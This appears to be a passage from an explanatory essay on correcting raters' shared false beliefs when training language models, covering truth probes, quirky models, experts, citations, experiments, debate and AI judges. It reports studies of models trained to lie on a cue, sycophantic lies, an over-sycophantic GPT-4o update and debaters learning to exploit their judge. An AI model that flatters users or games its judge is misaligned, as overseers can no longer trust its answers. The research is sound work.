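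Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that this holds for any yes-or-no property of the questions. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so they also ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They asked it whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the resulting probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy, and accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance.

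Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the random word with the opinion of a character called Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though the researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer. In a subtler version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt never stated her view on the text being tested. Almost half the probes from contrast-consistent search still predicted her answer. Those probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

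Adding more consistency rules might not help. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because doing so helps predict what those people write, and these beliefs would mostly obey the new rules too.

The same problem affects internal coherence maximisation. Suppose 200 misconceptions and 200 control claims are labelled according to popular belief, and the model can predict each label from the others with probability 0.93, but only 0.90 when the labels follow the truth. The popular labels then score about 13 higher in total log-probability and contain no contradictions, although they are wrong about all 200 misconceptions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods of this kind as favouring whatever the pretrained model assigns a high probability. If most people who write about a subject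 believe a falsehood, the model may well assign it a higher probability than the truth.

### Tests with stronger distractions

Canavan and colleagues, whose professor experiment was described earlier, tested how widespread this problem is. They compared plain prompting, prompts that reuse the model's own earlier labels as examples, contrast-consistent search, and a simpler method that takes the direction in which the paired activations differ most. They also tested a probe trained on easy number comparisons, and several combinations. They did not run internal coherence maximisation, but in earlier work the prompts with reused labels had reached similar accuracy with much less computation.

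The professor's opinion lowered most methods' scores by more than 10 percentage points. When the question was whether political statements were accurate, all but one of the methods tracked political leaning instead. Every method also tracked political leaning when the question was whether the same statements were left-wing, so changing the question did little to change which property the methods found. Similarly, when the question was which news comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness.

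*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes an attempted fix for contrast-consistent search, which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately to remove distracting features. This also brought no appreciable improvement when Canavan and colleagues tried it on the professor problems.

The methods also gave overconfident scores on questions with no factual answer. When tested on a mixture of mathematics solutions and political value judgements, they scored the value judgements about as decisively as the mathematics. A developer therefore can't assume that a confident score reflects knowledge stored in the model.

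Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggest a useful check. Before trusting one of these methods, the developer can add a random opinion to each audit question and see whether the method follows the opinion or the answer key. A method that follows the opinion fails the check, but one that passes might still follow a belief that nobody wrote into the prompt.

### Models that err on cue

An earlier experiment gave more hopeful results. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, the model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on the "Alice" questions, with correct labels, and applied them to the "Bob" questions.

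A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. When it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it still recovered 75%. A separate detector, also trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. So the models mostly kept a representation of the right answer that a probe could read, even while giving the wrong one.

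Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Probes that used no labels did worse, and worse still when trained on all the questions instead of only Alice's easy ones. For contrast-consistent search, one of these unlabeled methods, the share of the gap recovered fell from 54% to 15%.

Mistaken raters create a harder problem than Bob does. Mallen and colleagues' models also learned the right answers from Alice's labels during training, and a name in the prompt indicated when to give the wrong ones. A model tuned by people who believe the tongue map gets neither correct labels about it nor a cue for when to repeat the error. The developer could train a probe on the control claims, where the labels are reliable, but the truth and the raters' beliefs coincide on those claims, so the probe might learn to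 detect either one.

The developer could use the misconceptions in the audit to tell whether the probe tracks the truth or popular belief. They could train the probe on the controls and 150 of the misconceptions, then test it on the other 50, each paired with its correction. The AUROC would be near 1 if the probe tracks the truth and near 0 if it tracks popular belief, because it would then rank the misconceptions above their corrections.

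### Whether truth probes carry over

A probe that passes this test may still fail on a different kind of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its own answer to a science question and adopted the user's. They did about as badly when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements.

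A probe trained on all the kinds of claim did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only in one area, and that a probe trained on a single area can pick up a mixture of the two. Auditors should therefore train their probe on as many kinds of claim as possible, including cases in which the model gives way to a user. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss a new type of lie.

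Post-training also seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The chat versions reflect everything the developers did after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from human ratings. Ying and colleagues also didn't test falsehoods that raters had rewarded, which might resemble sycophantic lies or ordinary factual errors.

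Probe results are also hard to compare before and after tuning. If a probe stops marking the tongue map as false, either the model now represents the map differently or the probe no longer reads the model properly. Sutradhar and Roger faced this problem with their readout of words such as "false", and refitted it on each trained version to check. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also tests its probes before using them on tuned models, by training them on three subjects and scoring them on the fourth.

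A probe's scores also depend on the format of the text. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), moving a probe from plain text to chat shifted all its scores but left its direction intact. The paper therefore reports the gap between the scores of true and false statements rather than the scores themselves. It also cautions that truth probes may partly measure how likely or coherent a statement sounds, which would raise the score of a popular myth.

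A second probe in the same paper, trained to pick out falsehoods that people in a past era believed, pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's. The model thus seems to represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true". A probe trained on known misconceptions might therefore be able to tell the two apart, but a method without labels could find what people believed instead of what is true, because those beliefs also form a consistent set of answers.

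## Bringing in evidence that does not depend on the raters' belief

An audit needs correct answers to check against, and so does any attempt to correct ratings before training. Modelling the raters' beliefs requires someone to know where those beliefs are wrong, and methods that look for truth inside a model without labels are too unreliable to use unchecked. The developer therefore has to get the answers from another source, such as an expert, a document, an experiment, a debate or another AI model. Before paying for any of these, the developer should ask whether its answers would differ from the raters' if the raters were wrong.

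This test can be expressed numerically. Let a be the probability that a source rejects F if F is false and the raters believe it. Let b be the probability that the source rejects F if F is true. When the source rejects F, the odds of T are multiplied by a/b. For one more rater from the same schools, a and b are both about 0.1, so that rater's vote for T leaves the odds unchanged. For a physiologist who studies taste, a might be 0.95 and b 0.02. The factor would then be 47.5, which would raise the odds of 1.9:1 from the earlier example to about 90:1.

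A source can be accurate in general and still contain the raters' false belief. An encyclopedia that is right about 99% of topics will still include the tongue map if the person who wrote its article on taste copied it from a textbook.

### Expert raters

Experts can answer some questions that a careful outsider can't. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Samuel Bowman described a set of science questions written by people with doctoral-level training. Other specialists in the same subfield could answer them, but specialists from other sciences did poorly, even after searching the web for half an hour or more.

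Expert checking is slow, though, and it still lets mistakes through. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 1,042 legal questions written by students and the project's legal team. A legal assistant and three specialists reviewed the questions and edited 93% of them at least once, but one answer option still reads "thirty percent (10%)". In most areas of law only one specialist checked the questions, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

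The 15 models in that study produced 11,055 free-text answers, far too many for the experts to grade, so experts supplied a reference answer for each question and AI judges compared the models' answers with it. When legal experts graded a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, they ranked the models in nearly the same order as the AI judges had. A developer could do the same with taste by having one physiologist write T and an AI judge check thousands of answers against it.

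Experts don't provide independent evidence when their whole profession shares the belief. Most of the teachers in the survey mentioned earlier believed in learning styles. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium caused most of them. A panel of stomach specialists in 1975 would have made the same mistake as a panel of lay raters. It therefore helps to ask experts how they know something. A dentist may have learned the tongue map from the same diagram as everyone else, while someone who has measured taste thresholds has evidence that doesn't depend on the diagram.

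The developer also has to replace the crowd's votes with the physiologist's answer. If the developer just adds the physiologist as a 101st rater, F leads by 90 votes to 11 and the reward gap falls only from 2.2 to 2.1.

### Showing raters the sources

A cheaper option is to give ordinary raters the evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and collected passages to support its answers, so raters could check claims against those passages instead of researching the claims themselves. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) backed its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters found its answers plausible and supported on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

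This makes the raters' job easier, because someone who believes the tongue map can still judge fairly whether a passage supports an answer. But the GopherCite paper warns that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. The tongue map has plenty of supporting evidence, including a magazine diagram and decades of textbooks. If F cites a textbook and T cites a review of taste experiments, both answers have support, and raters may go back to choosing the one they already believed.

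Telling raters to check what each source measured can reduce this problem, because they would see that the diagram reports no measurements, unlike Collings's experiments. Raters should also count copies as one source, since many of the textbooks repeat the same diagram.

Many chatbots now search the web and link to what they find, so raters often already have sources, but they still need to open the links. Manrique and colleagues tested models without web access and found that only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong rule or didn't exist. Searching helps, but Manrique and colleagues also cite a study in which American legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still gave wrong answers 17–33% of the time.

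Raters must also get the source independently of the claim. In the JABER experiment, the arbitrator corrected the publication date of *The Hobbit* because it looked up its own evidence. If the model that wrote F also picks the sources, raters may see only the textbooks.

### Computation and experiment

Some claims can be checked without raters. A program can run code, check a proof or recompute a sum, and training can reward the model according to the result. Raters' beliefs don't affect whether a program crashes, so these checks provide independent evidence, provided that somebody has specified the right thing to check.

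Like gold questions, an automatic check can still reproduce the raters' error if its answer key contains it. For example, a program that grades answers about taste against a key copied from a school textbook that teaches F will always reward F.

For the tongue map, a real check is easy to design. Blindfold a volunteer, touch the back of the tongue with two swabs in random order, one dipped in sugar water and the other in plain water, and ask which was sweet before the mouth closes and the liquid spreads. If F is true, the volunteer can only guess and will be right half the time. Suppose that if T is true, the volunteer is right 90% of the time. Eighteen correct answers in 20 trials would then favour T by

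(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 1,600 to 1.

In the earlier example, where raters had a 10% chance of unanimously endorsing a claim like F if it were false, their unanimity could favour F by at most 10 to 1. Twenty trials therefore outweigh a crowd of any size. (A careful experimenter would test several people, since one volunteer might be unusual.)

Someone also has to record the result as it happened, unlike the schoolchildren who trusted the textbook over their own tongues.

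Some claims can be tested cheaply with swabs and sugar, but testing a claim about the long-term effects of a diet could take thousands of people and many years. A developer can't run an experiment for every factual claim in a training set, so it has to choose the ones where an error would matter most or where the raters' reasons look weakest.

### Teaching evaluators to spot misleading tactics

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to improve evaluators' judgement without giving them any facts about the claims. They analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and grouped the persuasion strategies into 13 types, such as appeals to authority, fear and conspiracy. They then wrote a briefing on how common these strategies are and which tend to appear together, with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make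 a claim false.

The experiment assigned 749 American adults to this briefing, one of three partial or alternative briefings, or none. Each person rated how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7. The main measure was the average rating of true claims minus that of false ones. The full briefing raised this measure by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, a difference that was not statistically significant. The increase was 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims about unfamiliar topics and 0.04 for claims about familiar ones. Belief in true claims stayed the same, so the briefing didn't make people doubt claims in general.

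The briefing had a larger effect on an AI evaluator, GPT-4o-mini, where the gap between ratings of true and false claims grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points. The reminder was essential for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lowered its ratings of true claims but not of false ones when the researchers left the reminder out.

More participants also dropped out when their briefing covered the strategies. About 85% completed the study, compared with 92% of the others, so the people who stayed may have been more motivated.

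I would not expect it to help with the tongue map.

People who believe F find the topic familiar, and F is a calm textbook statement with no fear or conspiracy in it. T might look more suspicious, because it implies that schools taught everyone something false. The briefing is better suited to answers that a model has tuned to persuade, because their wording contains clues. Even for those answers the evidence is indirect, since all the false claims in the study were AI-generated stories about recent events.

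### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Ideally, the model defending the correct answer exposes the other's mistakes, so the judge hears the evidence against a false belief they already hold.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate on people with strong views about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o, supplied with reference sources, argued for three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the judge could question them. For comparison, the judges also took part in consultancy, where a single model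 argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people across all its conditions. It covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half the judges started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

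| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy in both studies, but for sceptical judges its advantage over consultancy was only 4.7 percentage points and could be due to chance. The two groups in the COVID-19 study began with similar accuracy, so their general outlook did little to predict which claims they would get wrong. Carro and colleagues' judges are closer to the tongue-map case because their accuracy started below the 50% that guessing would give. About four in ten were still wrong after the debate.

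Mainstream judges corrected a similar share of their initial mistakes after debate (43%) and consultancy (42%). Debate's advantage was that they abandoned only 13% of their correct answers, compared with 36% after consultancy. A lone advocate can correct a mistaken judge about as well as a debate can, but does much more damage when arguing for the wrong side.

People who believe the tongue map are usually confident about it. Among Rahman and colleagues' most confident judges, debate corrected 33% of wrong answers and overturned 13% of right ones. If the 100 raters responded in the same way, the vote would move from 90–10 to about 61–39. The majority would still favour F, but the reward gap would fall from 2.2 to about 0.45. With β = 1 and a base model that asserts F 5% of the time, the tuned policy would assert it 8% of the time instead of 32%. A developer who kept only the majority label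 would lose all of this benefit. If all 100 raters initially chose F, about 33 would switch to T after the debate, which would give the developer a reason to look the question up.

Combining several judges' votes improved accuracy further. In Carro and colleagues' study, votes weighted by confidence were correct 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy any more.

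Debate takes a lot of time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes each, so putting one question to 100 raters would take about 18 hours. Bowman's talk described a more intensive study, in which student debaters argued about long stories that the judges hadn't read. After months of practice, the judges reached about 84% accuracy, but they were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions. Bowman also worried that people may have blind spots that training can't remove.

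The developer must also assign one debater to argue for T and against the tongue map. If a policy always asserts the tongue map, two of its answers will differ only in wording, and a debate over which is better will never cover the physiology. The debater arguing for T must know of evidence the judge can check.

Using debate to train models also risks teaching the debaters to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used an AI judge, describes this as the default outcome unless the developer restricts the debaters. Limiting the length of their arguments prevented it, but a short argument may leave no room to explain a subtle error. Accuracy also levelled off below what training on automatically checked answers achieved.

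### AI judges in place of people

AI judges are cheap, don't tire, and are trained on far more text than any human rater has read. Many will identify the tongue map as false. But they learned from text that people wrote, and different models learned from much of the same text, so a panel of them can share an error just as a group of human raters can.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' answers are after allowing for their accuracy. Their measure adjusts for chance as the kappa statistic does for raters, but it defines chance agreement as how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, their similarity is about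 0.71.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. The researchers also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

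The Colombian law test shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. With three wrong options, two models picking at random would match only a third of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

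The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting does not help. But shared errors removed most of the benefit expected from voting, since a majority would have been right about 98% of the time if the models had erred independently. Some of these errors had little to do with misconceptions about law. Models tended to miss questions whose correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", and some questions relied on documents the models hadn't seen.

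Results for AI judges in debates are mixed. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and it reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. When Carro and colleagues told models to hold a false general belief, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. These models may just have been following the instruction, so the result is weak evidence about beliefs that a model has picked up in training.

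A panel of different models is better than several copies of one. In Carro and colleagues' study, discussion improved the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model did slightly worse. But mixing models protects only against errors that some of them don't make. An AI judge passes the test more reliably when it works from outside evidence, such as the physiologist's reference answer, than when it relies on its own memory.

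### Written rules about truth

Developers also publish rules on how their models should treat facts. OpenAI announced the current version of its rules on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five values behind them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update had already clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", which would include a user's belief in the tongue map.

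Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to be truthful and calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match the evidence, even where that evidence conflicts with the position of an official scientific body. Their reason is that people "need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*).

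The constitution therefore explicitly puts evidence ahead of expert consensus. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, told models to consider both a view's support and the strength of its evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The difference between putting evidence first and weighing it alongside support could matter for a claim like the old theory of ulcers, which had wide support and weak evidence. Both approaches favour T on the tongue map, as long as whoever applies them knows the physiology.

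However, a rule about honesty contains no information about the tongue. If 100 raters use either document to choose between F and T, the 90 who believe the map will mark T as untruthful, following the rule as they understand it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow OpenAI's rules, but on a question of fact, any such test needs a grader who knows the answer.

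Ratings can also override a rule during training. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy. The update's changes included an extra reward based on user feedback.

### Deciding about the tongue map, and about a claim nobody can test

For the tongue map, the developer should first read a review of the experiments, such as Spence's, and ask someone who has measured taste to check the wording of T, because these sources pass the test with the least effort. If the review and the expert disagreed, the developer could settle the matter by testing people's tongues with swabs. A debate would take 18 hours of raters' time and probably still leave F ahead. Once the answer is clear, the developer should replace all 100 votes with a label in favour of T, correct any gold questions that repeat the map, and check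 other claims that raters say they learned from the same textbooks.

Now suppose that 90 of 100 raters prefer an answer that says intelligent life exists elsewhere in our galaxy. No expert, document or experiment can currently settle this. The raters would vote the same way whether or not such life exists, so their votes are not evidence either way. The developer should discard the votes and reward a third answer, U, which explains that nobody knows and describes what astronomers have searched for and found. Astronomers can check that description even though they can't answer the original question.

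Discarding the votes isn't enough by itself, because the policy would still answer as the base model did. Suppose the base model answers yes 45% of the time, no 45% and U 10%. If U scores 2.2 higher than the other two, the tuned policy will answer U 50% of the time at β = 1 and 90% at β = 2. Setting that score is a policy decision for the developer, who should revisit it if astronomers ever confirm a signal.
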